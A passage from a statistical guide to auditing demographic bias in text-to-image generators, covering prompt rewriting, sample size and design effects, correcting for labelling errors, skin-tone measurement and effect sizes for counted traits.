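- an occupation with one demographic attribute, such as "An Asian botanist"
- the same with an activity, such as listening to music
- a long description that a language model had written from the occupation

When rewriting prompts at the fourth level, the language model often added words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s" to ones that had mentioned neither gender nor age.

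Park and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, with fixed seeds, on each of eight generators. Four of these use a large language model to process the prompt, and the other four use older text encoders. Another AI model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and a bias score from 0 to 1 measured how far the labels were from equal shares. The score excluded traits that the prompt specified. The generators with language models had higher average scores at every level of detail.

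This comparison can't show that the language models caused the difference, because the two groups of generators also differ in their training data, size and design. The ranking also depends partly on which model does the labelling. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has an older text encoder, scored 0.886, and SANA 1.5, which uses a language model, scored 0.859.

In a more controlled test, Park and colleagues changed only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the language model. They deleted these instructions in two generators, then tried their own method, FairPro, in which the language model considers which stereotypes each prompt might evoke and then writes new instructions for that prompt.

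| Generator | Default instructions | No instructions | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |

Deleting the default instructions lowered the scores by only about 0.01, except for gender on SANA 1.5, where the score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. The default instructions therefore explain little of the skew in these two generators. FairPro had a larger effect, so instructions can still change who appears in the images.

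Some systems process the prompt with a language model without rewriting it. In Qwen-Image and SANA, the image generator receives the language model's internal representation of the prompt, so there may be no rewritten text to inspect. Park and colleagues had the language models put these representations into words, and the demographics in that text matched those in the images 64% of the time.

If a service reveals the rewritten prompt, the auditor should save it with each image. If the auditor can turn rewriting off, running the audit with and without it shows how much skew the rewriting adds. The auditor should also find out whether the service rewrites the prompt once for a whole batch, because the images in that batch then share any details the rewriting added.

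### How many images to generate

The number of images to generate depends on the smallest difference the audit needs to detect. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. A common target is 80% power with a two-sided test at a significance level of 0.05.

For two proportions, the calculation uses Cohen's h, the difference between two shares after an arcsine transformation. The transformation gives every share nearly the same standard error, 1/√n for n images, whether the share is near 50% or near 90%. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n images is then √(2/n). To give 80% power, h has to be 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that the estimate falls short only 20% of the time. Solving for n gives

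n = 2 × 2.80² ÷ h² ≈ 15.7 ÷ h² images per group.

| Cohen's h | Example | Images per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% against 60% | 392 |
| 0.5 | 50% against 74% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 50% against 86% | 25 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many images. With 20 images per prompt, a common choice, a comparison of two prompts has 80% power only for differences of about h = 0.89 or more, such as 50% against 89%. If one of the shares is a fixed benchmark, such as a workforce statistic, half as many images per prompt are enough, because only the generated images vary by chance.

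Small batches can also make a generator look more skewed than it is. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) uses ten images per profession and measures the average share of whichever gender is in the majority. A balanced generator would still score about 62%, because only about a quarter of its ten-image batches would split five and five. With 100 images per profession, it would score about 54%. The bias score of Park and colleagues must have a similar problem, since it also measures distance from equal shares in batches of ten.

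### Twelve images per specialty

A sample that is too small can lead a study to report no bias, as in *What Goes In, Must Come Out* (Lin, Pandit and colleagues, 2024). According to its subtitle, generative AI "does not present algorithmic bias" across race and gender in medical specialties. The team asked DALL-E 2 for faces of doctors in 19 specialties and kept 12 images for each. Two reviewers labelled gender and race, and a third settled disagreements. The team compared the gender and race shares in each specialty with those of American medical residents. They found no significant differences at a threshold of p < 0.05 ÷ 19, or about 0.0026, which they set to account for the 19 specialties.

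The gender results hold up when recalculated from the published counts, in that no p-value is below 0.0026. The smallest is about 0.006, for dermatology. All 12 generated dermatologists looked like women, while 39% of dermatology residents are men. A 95% confidence interval for DALL-E 2's share of men in dermatology is 0% to 26%, which excludes 39%. In radiation oncology, men made up a third of the images and two thirds of the residents, with a p-value of about 0.015.

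The test had very little power. In psychiatry, where 49% of residents are men, the difference would have been significant only if all 12 psychiatrists drawn were men or all 12 were women. A generator that drew men for 90% of psychiatrists would have passed about 72% of the time. DALL-E 2 drew seven men, which gives a confidence interval of 32% to 81%, so its true rate could be the same as the residents' or as high as about 80%.

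For race, the study left out groups with too few images. No face looked Black in 11 of the 19 specialties. The test could therefore miss a generator that never drew a Black doctor in a specialty.

Combining the specialties makes better use of the data. Of the 228 faces, 162 (71%) looked white, compared with an average of about 60% of residents across the 19 specialties. With each specialty treated as one observation, the gap is 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 21. Lin and colleagues did not plan this comparison, so it needs confirmation from new images, but it is evidence against the claim in the subtitle. The same calculation for gender shows no clear overall gap, with men making up 52% of the images and an average of 56% of residents.

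Lin and colleagues acknowledge that 12 images per specialty is a limitation and call the study a starting point. A claim that there is no meaningful difference requires a confidence interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter. For a benchmark of 50% and a tolerance of ten points either way, this takes at least 96 images, even if the observed share is exactly 50%.

Non-significant results can mislead in large audits too. Kolli and colleagues called the link between an occupation and a label "invariant" if a test found no significant change across prompt wordings, and 93.3% of the links met this criterion. But the average label appeared in only 1.2% of images, and a test has little power to detect changes in such rare labels. Camera labels such as "wide framing" appeared in 23.5% of images on average, and only 64.9% of their links met the criterion. Camera labels may be more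 sensitive to wording, but the test's greater power for common labels would produce the same pattern.

### Why images from one prompt are not independent evidence

Images generated from one prompt with a new random seed each time are independent draws from that prompt's distribution, so *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) treats the number of images that match a bias as binomial, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. This is correct for a claim about that exact prompt. But a claim about a feature, such as "nurse" or "neutral wording", is meant to cover many prompts. Images from the same prompt share the effects of its particular wording, so generating more of them can't show what another wording would produce.

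The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two images from the same prompt are than two images from different prompts with the same feature. It is 0 if the prompts don't differ, and 1 if every prompt always gives the same result. With m images per prompt, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size. For five templates with 20 images each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 100 images are worth about 34 independent ones.

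| Templates | Images per template | Total images | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 2.9 | 34 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |

Generating ten times as many images from the same five templates adds only 14 to the effective sample, while spreading the original 100 images over 20 templates doubles it. The effective sample cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 50 for five templates. The sample-size rule requires 63 independent images per group to detect h = 0.5, so five templates would never be enough. Ten templates would need 16 images each, and 20 would need five each.

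The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. Balestri's shares for four neutral wordings imply a ρ of about 0.45 for GPT Image 1.5 and 0.07 for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, although four prompts give only rough estimates. The 1,600 images from GPT Image 1.5 give about as much information about neutral wordings in general as nine independent images would, and those from Gemini about as much as 55. Every image counts in full if the results are used to describe only those four exact prompts.

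The study of medical specialties shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If its 228 faces were independent, the confidence interval for the 11-point gap in white faces would run from about 5 to 18 points. Treating the specialties as the units widens the interval to between 2 and 21 points, because the gap varies across specialties.

The formula overstates the loss when both groups use the same templates. If "a portrait of" raises the share of men equally for nurses and doctors, the effect cancels out of the comparison. Templates add uncertainty only when they affect the two occupations differently.

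For a fixed total number of images, generating one per prompt gives the largest effective sample, but it makes it impossible to estimate ρ or the distribution of images for any single prompt. Generating several images from each of many prompts is usually the best compromise.

### Resampling whole occupations

The design effect works for simple shares. For more complicated measures, an auditor can use a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of images.

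Kolli and colleagues used one in their study of settings. They made ten images for each of 1,656 prompts on four generators, 66,240 images in all, and had GPT-5-mini label 30 attributes, including gender, age, clothing, mood and weather. Their concentration score is 1 minus the Shannon entropy of the labels, divided by its maximum. It is 0 when the labels are evenly spread and 1 when every image has the same one. Pooled over all the occupations, the score rose from 0.452 for bare prompts to 0.499 for prompts with unrelated settings, an increase of 0.047. The bootstrap estimated how much this would vary with a different set of occupations:

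1. Draw 92 occupations at random from the list of 92, putting each one back after drawing it. Some occupations appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the images of each occupation drawn, and count them twice if the occupation was drawn twice.
3. Pool the labels, recompute the concentration score for bare and for unrelated prompts, and subtract the first from the second.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.
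5. Sort the 1,000 differences and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

The average difference was 0.045, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.050. The average is slightly below the 0.047 in the real data, probably because each resample contains only about 58 different occupations, which changes the pooled mix of labels. Resampling individual images would have treated images of the same occupation as independent evidence and would probably have made the interval too narrow. Dai and colleagues resampled whole sets of three prompts for the same reason.

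For the better-matched comparison between unrelated and related settings, the difference was 0.072, with an interval from 0.054 to 0.082.

These intervals apply to the pooled score. When Kolli and colleagues scored each occupation separately and averaged the results, the average fell from 0.724 for bare prompts to 0.694 for unrelated settings. They used equal numbers of images for this comparison because small batches look more concentrated. For the attributes of people alone, the pooled score rose from 0.457 to 0.499, while the average for single occupations fell from 0.757 to 0.721. Unrelated settings made different occupations look more alike, but they did not make the images of a typical occupation more uniform. A bootstrap can't reveal this difference, because it measures the uncertainty of the quantity the auditor chose.

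This bootstrap also covers only the choice of occupations, not errors by the labelling model or a different choice of generators. It needs a reasonable number of groups to resample. Five templates allow only 126 different resamples, and if all five are unusual, every resample will be too.

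## Labelling the people in the images and correcting for labelling errors

An audit calculates demographic shares from the labels given to people in the images. If some labels are wrong, generating more images makes the estimated shares more precise but does not correct the error. The labels can come from human raters, face-analysis software, or a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words.

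### Human raters

Human judgement is the usual standard for checking software, but raters often disagree with one another. Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the stereotypes*, asked three reviewers to label 1,200 images of anaesthesiologists from DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

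which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. For race, kappa ranged from 0.13 for DALL-E 2's heads of department to 0.87 for Midjourney's obstetric anaesthesiologists.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. About 96% of the labels for DALL-E 2's heads of department were "white", and two raters who used that label at random 96% of the time would agree on 92% of images. If the kappa of 0.13 for these labels refers to a choice between white and non-white, it corresponds to about 93% agreement. For the age of the same people, kappa was 0.04, and the raters often disagreed. Their labels were mostly split between middle-aged (41%) and old (57%), so chance agreement was 50%, and actual agreement was only about 52%. Publishing the raw agreement next to kappa would let readers tell the two situations apart.

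Some race categories are much harder to apply than others. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports how well two team members and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed when labelling the same 300 images. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463. When they disagreed about that label, the alternative was usually "white" (59%) or "Asian" (33%), and Gemini tended to choose "Hispanic" for faces that the people considered white. Hispanic people can have any appearance, so the share of faces labelled "Hispanic" depends heavily on who labels them.

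### Software and vision-language models

Automatic labellers do very well in some tests and poorly in others. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three programs on 1,832 faces from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", treating the demographics in the prompt as the correct labels. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, used 1,000 generated images with labels from ten annotators.

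| Labeller | Correct answers from | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Prompts | 99.7% | 95.7% | – |
| CLIP | Prompts | 99.9% | 95.3% | – |
| DeepFace | Prompts | 92.7% | 87.7% | – |
| CLIP | Annotators | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| InternVL | Annotators | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, after extra training on faces | Annotators | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

CLIP's accuracy for race differs by 24 points between the two tests. The test with prompted faces had only four categories (white, Black, Asian and Indian), and prompts that name a group may produce faces unusually easy to classify. It also left out Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces, which are the hardest to label. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that FairFace frequently labelled generated faces from these two groups as Indian.

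Labelling accuracy can also vary between generators. Kolli and colleagues checked their automatic age labels against human annotations and found that the labels were 100% accurate for SDXL images but 65% accurate for FLUX.1 images. A measured difference in age between the two generators' images could therefore come partly from labelling errors.

Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. Dai and colleagues had people and two vision-language models rate how stereotyped each image was. Human and model ratings correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but only at 0.51 and 0.60 for less visible categories. For one image of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, people gave an average rating of 0.42 out of 5, while both models gave 4.

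Many audits validate their labels on very few images. In Gupta and Brown's comparison of Stable Diffusion versions, one author reviewed 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The 95% confidence interval for that agreement rate is about 87% to 99%. A sample of 50 from four versions contains about 12 images per version, of which perhaps three show women. That is too few to tell whether DeepFace mislabels women more often for one version than for another.

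Contreras also used a single human rater, whose labels agreed with the automated judge's at a kappa of 0.92. They typically disagreed about obscured faces, for which the rater inferred a gender more readily than the judge did. Both audits used only two categories, so high agreement does not show how many faces viewers would call ambiguous if they had that option.

### Measuring skin tone

Labelling people by skin tone avoids racial categories but has its own measurement problems. The Fitzpatrick scale, which originally described how skin reacts to sunlight, has six types and distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. The Monk scale has ten tones and covers the darker range more fully. A rater can pick the closest tone by eye, or a program can compute it from the pixels.

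Programs usually measure skin colour in CIELAB, a colour system with one value for lightness (L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white), one for red against green (a*) and one for yellow against blue (b*). Mucher and colleagues averaged the colour of the skin pixels in each face and analysed these values directly instead of sorting faces into Monk tones, because they found neighbouring tones hard to separate by sampled colour. This let them detect differences between generators that a count of race labels would miss. Among faces labelled Black, average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast.

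The colour of a pixel depends on the light as well as the skin. Warm or dim light makes the same face measure darker, and lighting can move a face by more than one step on the Monk scale, according to experiments that Balestri cites. His audit of neutral prompts tried to remove this effect in several steps:

1. Even out the contrast in lightness, then blend the result equally with the original image.
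2. Estimate the colour of the light from the brightest background pixels, and correct the whole image for it.
3. Keep the skin of the face and remove the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
4. Sort the remaining pixels into four colour clusters, and average the largest ones until they cover at least 36% of the skin.
5. Find the closest tone on each scale.

The second step assumes that the brightest part of the background is neutral in colour, which is false for a sunset or a yellow wall. If farmers appear outdoors at dusk and accountants in offices, any leftover lighting error will look like a link between occupation and skin tone.

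Errors caused by make-up are harder to correct. For the prompt "a person", the average Monk skin tone was 5.14 for Gemini and 3.52 for GPT Image 1.5, where higher numbers are darker. But nearly all of Gemini's people looked like women, while most of GPT's looked like men, and Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, which shifts the measured colour. Comparing only the women from the two generators would partly control for this.

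### How errors shrink an effect size

For a trait with two categories, two numbers describe a labeller's errors. If the audit counts men, sensitivity (Se) is the share of men that the labeller correctly labels as men, and specificity (Sp) is the share of women that it correctly labels as women. "Correctly" here means as human viewers would label them. If the true share of men is p, then

observed share = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

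The first term covers the men labelled as men and the second covers the women labelled as men. If Se and Sp are the same for two prompts, subtracting one observed share from the other gives

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference.

The factor Se + Sp − 1, also known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses at random. With Se = Sp = 0.95, it is 0.90:

| | True | Observed |
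|---|---|---|
| Share of men, prompt A | 99% | 94.1% |
| Share of men, prompt B | 90% | 86.0% |
| Difference in proportions | 9.0 points | 8.1 points |
| Cohen's h | 0.44 | 0.28 |

These labelling errors reduce the difference in proportions by 10% but Cohen's h by 38%. The arcsine transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 94.1% to 99% changes the transformed value much more than the step from 86% to 90%. Labelling errors therefore reduce h most when nearly all of a generator's images show the same group, which is common in these audits. Under the rule of 15.7 ÷ h², they also raise the number of images needed for 80% power from 80 per prompt with perfect labels to 206.

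Equal error rates pull every share towards 50%, so a skewed generator looks more balanced than it is. When the two rates differ, they pull the shares towards (1 − Sp) ÷ (2 − Se − Sp) instead. This is 75% for Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7, an example in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

False positives distort the measured shares of rare categories most, a problem that *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes for content moderation. If 1% of the people in a set of images belong to a group and Se = Sp = 0.95, the observed share is 5.9%, and 84% of the faces with that label are mistakes. In Balestri's audit, DeepFace labelled 42 of Gemini's 1,600 faces as Latino or Hispanic. It would produce the same count if the images contained no Latino or Hispanic faces and it gave that label to one white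 face in 38.

### How errors can create an effect

Errors that are the same for every prompt can shrink a real difference between prompts but can't create one. Errors that vary with the prompt can. Suppose that men make up exactly half of the people for two occupations. In one, every face is visible, and the labeller has Se = Sp = 0.95. In the other, surgical masks or helmets hide part of the face, and the labeller calls a quarter of the women men, so Sp falls to 0.75. The observed shares are then

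- visible faces: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50%
- covered faces: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 60%

The labelling has created a ten-point gap. With 400 images per occupation, the gap would have a p-value of about 0.004, even though the labeller is right for 90% of all the images.

A uniform could have the same effect if the labeller relies on clothing, and so could an art style with few facial details. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Demographic Inference with Large Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that a model labelled a baby boy as female, possibly because of his bunny outfit. This is only one example, but the validation studies above can't rule the problem out because they don't report separate error rates for covered faces or uniforms.

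The best measurements of errors that vary between prompts come from studies of text. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that marked whether language models made unsupported claims. The scorer agreed with a reference rater, another language model, on 92% of 288 responses. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt, but the samples were too small to establish that the rates differed. A test on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. The gap between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels and 2.3 according to the reference rater's, a distortion of seven points (confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8).

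Even if a classifier's error rate depends only on gender, its overall error rate can vary between prompts, because the prompts change the mix of men and women. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of how emotion words affect generated faces, used an attractiveness classifier that was wrong for 23% of women and 9% of men. The study argued that for such errors to explain its results, the false-positive rate would also have to differ enough between angry and neutral faces to account for a 13.9-point gap.

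Gupta and Brown found 76.4% men across all four Stable Diffusion versions. If the true share were 50%, DeepFace would have had to label more than half of the women as men, which is hard to believe. The four-point rise from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL is less certain, because mislabelling about one more woman in six for SDXL could produce it, and the check of 50 images was too small to detect that.

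### Correcting a share

Solving the formula for the observed share gives an estimate of the true one:

p = (observed share + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. For prompt B above, it gives (0.86 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 90%, the true share.

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) applied the same algebra to image generators and called the method Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM). To test it, they collected human labels for about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and for about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They drew 30 batches of 400 images, averaged the share of images the classifier assigned to each group, and corrected that average using the classifier's error rates on real photographs.

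| Images and classifier | Women, by human label | Women, by classifier | After CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual", CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person", CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

ResNet-18 was about 97% accurate, but its estimate was still off by more than three percentage points. Its relative error was 4.98%, larger than the relative improvements of 0.32% to 2.35% reported for some published methods of making generators fairer. The Stable Diffusion rows also fit the formula for differences. CLIP's J was 0.973, so the true gap of 36.2 points between the two prompts should shrink to 35.2 when measured with CLIP, and the measured gap was 35.3.

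CLEAM's interval treats Se and Sp as known exactly. In practice, the auditor estimates them from a validation sample, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues, who work on language models that grade answers, include it in the standard error:

√[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1),

where o is the observed share, n is the number of images in the audit, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of men and women in the validation sample. The table shows the 95% margins for 400 independent images and a true share of 90%, without the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add:

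| Se and Sp | Observed share | Margin before correction | Corrected, Se and Sp known | Corrected, 100 men and 100 women validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | ±3.4 points | ±3.8 points | ±5.7 points |
| 0.75 | 70% | ±4.5 points | ±9.0 points | ±17.8 points |

Generating more images can't remove the uncertainty from validation. Even with unlimited images, the margin in the first row would still be ±4.3 points. Choosing the validation images well helps more. At a true share of 90%, errors in labelling men matter far more than errors in labelling women, so validating 180 men and 20 women would reduce the margin from ±5.7 to ±5.1 points.

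When images are clustered within prompts, the auditor can include the labelling error in a cluster bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for peer reviews, redrawing both the papers and the error rates in each round. It also set corrected shares to zero when they were negative, which happens if the observed share is smaller than the false-positive rate.

### Correcting a difference between prompts

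Correcting the results for both prompts with the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can make the comparison less accurate. In the example with covered faces, using Se = Sp = 0.95 for both leaves the share for visible faces at 50% but raises the share for covered faces from 60% to 61.1%, so the false gap grows from 10 to 11.1 percentage points. With the correct specificity for covered faces, 0.75, their corrected share is 50%.

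Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious failure when comparing two language models on biology questions. The judge's J differed by about 0.3 between the two models. Using the same error rates for both made the estimated difference in accuracy clearly negative, when the true difference was positive. Such a mismatch distorts the result more as J gets smaller.

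Separate corrections avoid this problem but need many more human labels. Crayton had 48 validation cases per prompt. The correction reduced an observed gap from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. That interval is too wide to establish even the direction of the effect.

It is often better to have people label a random sample of images from each prompt and use those labels directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Fiedler found more stable than the classical correction, combines them with the automatic labels. In its simplest form,

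estimated share = human share in the sample + (automatic share in all images − automatic share in the sample).

If people label 88% of a sample as men, and the software labels 84% of the same sample and 86% of all the images as men, the estimate is 88 + (86 − 84) = 90%. The method doesn't divide by J, so poor labelling software distorts the estimate less. The raters should not see the automatic labels or, where possible, the prompts, because knowing that a picture came from the prompt "a nurse" could influence how they label an ambiguous face.

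### Images without a usable label

Some images show nobody, several people, or a person whose traits are unclear. If the auditor drops these images, the result describes only the images that were labelled successfully. This matters when the prompt affects how often labelling succeeds.

Regenerating images that are hard to label removes ambiguous people from the sample, however often the generator draws them. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) did this, replacing every image that annotators disagreed about or marked "unsure" until all the labels were unanimous. Gisselbaek and colleagues instead counted "undetermined" race as non-white, which gives the lowest possible share of white people but doesn't show how much higher the share could be.

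Bounds like those for refused images show the full range, with all the unclear images counted first as men and then as women:

| Prompt | Men | Women | Unclear | Men among labelled | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a surgeon" | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| "a pharmacist" | 48 | 48 | 4 | 50% | 48% | 52% |

In this invented example, the gap among labelled images is 25 points. Depending on how the unclear faces would be labelled, the gap across all images could be as small as 60 − 52 = 8 points or as large as 80 − 48 = 32, so surgeons are more often men in these images in either case. These bounds don't account for chance variation. With 100 images per prompt, the margin of error on the eight-point gap is about ±14 points, so a gap that small doesn't establish a difference for the generator in general.

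The range for a difference between two prompts is as wide as their unclear shares added together. In the test with prompted faces, DeepFace gave no usable race label for 7.5% of faces and FairFace gave none for 2.5%. At those rates, the range would be 15 points wide with DeepFace and five with FairFace, not counting errors in the labels they did give.

Images with no person need different treatment because they have no trait to infer. The auditor can report them as a separate outcome and calculate each group's share among the images that show someone. Software can hide these cases by returning a label even when it finds no face. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that allows this, although they report that every image contained a face.

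When an image shows several people, the auditor has to choose whom to count. Balestri labelled only the largest face, which favours whoever stands in front. If the prompt "a surgeon" produces a man in the foreground and a woman assisting behind him, this rule counts only the man, while counting everyone gives an even split. Counting everyone measures the makeup of all the people shown, and a bootstrap then has to resample whole images rather than individual people.

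## Effect sizes for traits that are counted

Auditors usually record perceived gender and race as categories and count the images in each. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) generated 50 images for each of 30 professions on each of four generators and tested every result against an even split of men and women. About 92% of the 120 results were statistically significant, and the paper concluded that no generator did better than the others. But with 50 images, an exact test is significant whether 33 or all 50 show men. A generator that drew 33 men for every profession would therefore get as many significant results as one that drew only men, although its effect sizes would be much smaller.

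### Two prompts, several measures

The example is again Balestri's counts for GPT Image 1.5, which were 255 men and 145 women for "a person" and 110 men and 290 women for "someone". In the formulas below, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men for the two prompts (0.6375 and 0.275), a and b are the numbers of men and women for the first prompt, c and d are those for the second, and N is the total number of images.

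| Measure | Formula | Range | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in proportions | p₁ − p₂ | −100 to 100 points | 36.3 points | 29.8 to 42.7 |
| Ratio | p₁ ÷ p₂ | 0 upwards, 1 = no difference | 2.32 | 1.95 to 2.76 |
| Odds ratio | ad ÷ bc | 0 upwards, 1 = no difference | 4.64 | 3.44 to 6.26 |
| Cohen's h | 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂ | −3.14 to 3.14 | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| Phi | (ad − bc) ÷ √(product of the row and column totals) | −1 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.43 |
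| Cramér's V, Cohen's w | √(χ² ÷ N) in a two-by-two table | 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.43 |

The difference is the easiest to explain: "a person" gives about 36 more men than "someone" in every 100 images. The ratio depends on which gender the auditor counts. Men appear 2.3 times as often for "a person" as for "someone", but women appear exactly twice as often for "someone".

The odds of a man are the number of men per woman, which is 1.76 for "a person" and 0.38 for "someone". Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.64. Counting women instead inverts the ratio to 1 ÷ 4.64, but the strength of the association stays the same. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of shares, which here would make the effect look twice as large as it is.

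*Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* notes that the odds ratio doesn't change when a whole row or column of the table is multiplied by a constant. The other measures lack this property. Suppose the auditor had kept every image of a woman but only one in five images of men. The shares of men would fall to 26% and 7%, and the difference would shrink from 36 points to 19, but the odds ratio would still be 4.64. The odds ratio is therefore useful when someone has already selected the images by the trait under study.

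Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each image coded 1 or 0 for the prompt and 1 or 0 for the gender. V and w give the same number but are calculated from χ², the statistic behind the usual test for a table of counts. If the prompt made no difference, we would expect 182.5 men and 217.5 women for each prompt. Each of the four observed counts differs from its expected count by 72.5, and summing (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over the four cells gives χ² = 105.9. Dividing by 800 images and taking the square root gives 0.36. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, show algebraically that the three measures are equal in a two-by-two table, apart from the sign.

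Each effect size has its own formula for the interval. For the difference, the margin is 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂], where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. For the odds ratio, the auditor takes the logarithm, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and converts back. The method for the ratio is the same, but with a slightly different standard error. The margin for h is 1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), from the variance that *A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* (Jackson, Baker and Bowden, 2012) uses for clinical trials.

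In *Phi, Fei, Fo, Fum*, Ben-Shachar, Patil and colleagues (2023) calculate an interval for V and w by finding the true effects that would put the observed χ² at the edge of its likely range. Their R package, effectsize, gives a one-sided interval by default, with an upper limit of 1.00 that is only the top of the scale. An auditor who wants a range like the ones above has to request a two-sided interval.

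All these formulas treat the images as independent, so the intervals apply only to these two exact prompts.

### What the arcsine does

The arcsine transformation stretches the ends of the scale because a gap of the same size is easier to detect there. With 100 images, the standard error of a share is five percentage points if the true share is 50%, but one point if it is 1%. The last column gives the number of images per prompt from the rule 15.7 ÷ h².

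| Shares | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h | Images per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1.10 | 1.22 | 0.10 | 1,565 |
| 1% and 6% | 5 points | 6.00 | 6.32 | 0.29 | 181 |
| 94% and 99% | 5 points | 1.05 | 6.32 | 0.29 | 181 |

The second and third rows have the same h because a rise in men from 94% to 99% is also a fall in women from 6% to 1%. The ratio of men's shares is only 1.05, even though women's share has fallen by five-sixths.

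Jackson and colleagues describe a family of measures with the logarithm of the odds ratio at one end, the difference in percentage points at the other, and the arcsine difference in between. The arcsine difference gives changes near 0% and 100% more weight than the difference in percentage points does, but less than the odds ratio does.

This makes h a good choice for planning an audit, and for sorting a long list of prompt features when some concern common traits and others rare ones. Percentage points are better for reporting what users will see. In all three rows, the change affects five images in every hundred. A group's change from 1% to 6% is easier to detect than one from 50% to 55%, but whether it matters more is a question about representation. An auditor who ranks features by h should still report the two shares beside each value.

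Differences in percentage points are also safer than ratios for very rare traits. If a group appears in four of 400 images for one prompt and one of 400 for another, the ratio is 4, with an interval from 0.4 to 36. The difference is 0.75 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to 2.3. We can therefore tell that any gap in points is small, but we can tell almost nothing about the ratio. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in 21 heart surgery trials with only 20 strokes in total, where the odds ratio was very uncertain but the difference in risk was clearly small.

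### When a category is empty

Generators often produce no images in some category, and several measures fail when this happens. In Gupta and Brown's data, all 20 construction workers from GPT-image-1 looked like men, as did 396 of the 400 from the four Stable Diffusion versions. The odds for GPT-image-1 are 20 ÷ 0, so the odds ratio has no finite value.

A common remedy, which *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* describes for clinical trials, is to add 0.5 to every cell. Here it gives

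(20.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (396.5 ÷ 4.5) = 41 ÷ 88.1 = 0.47.
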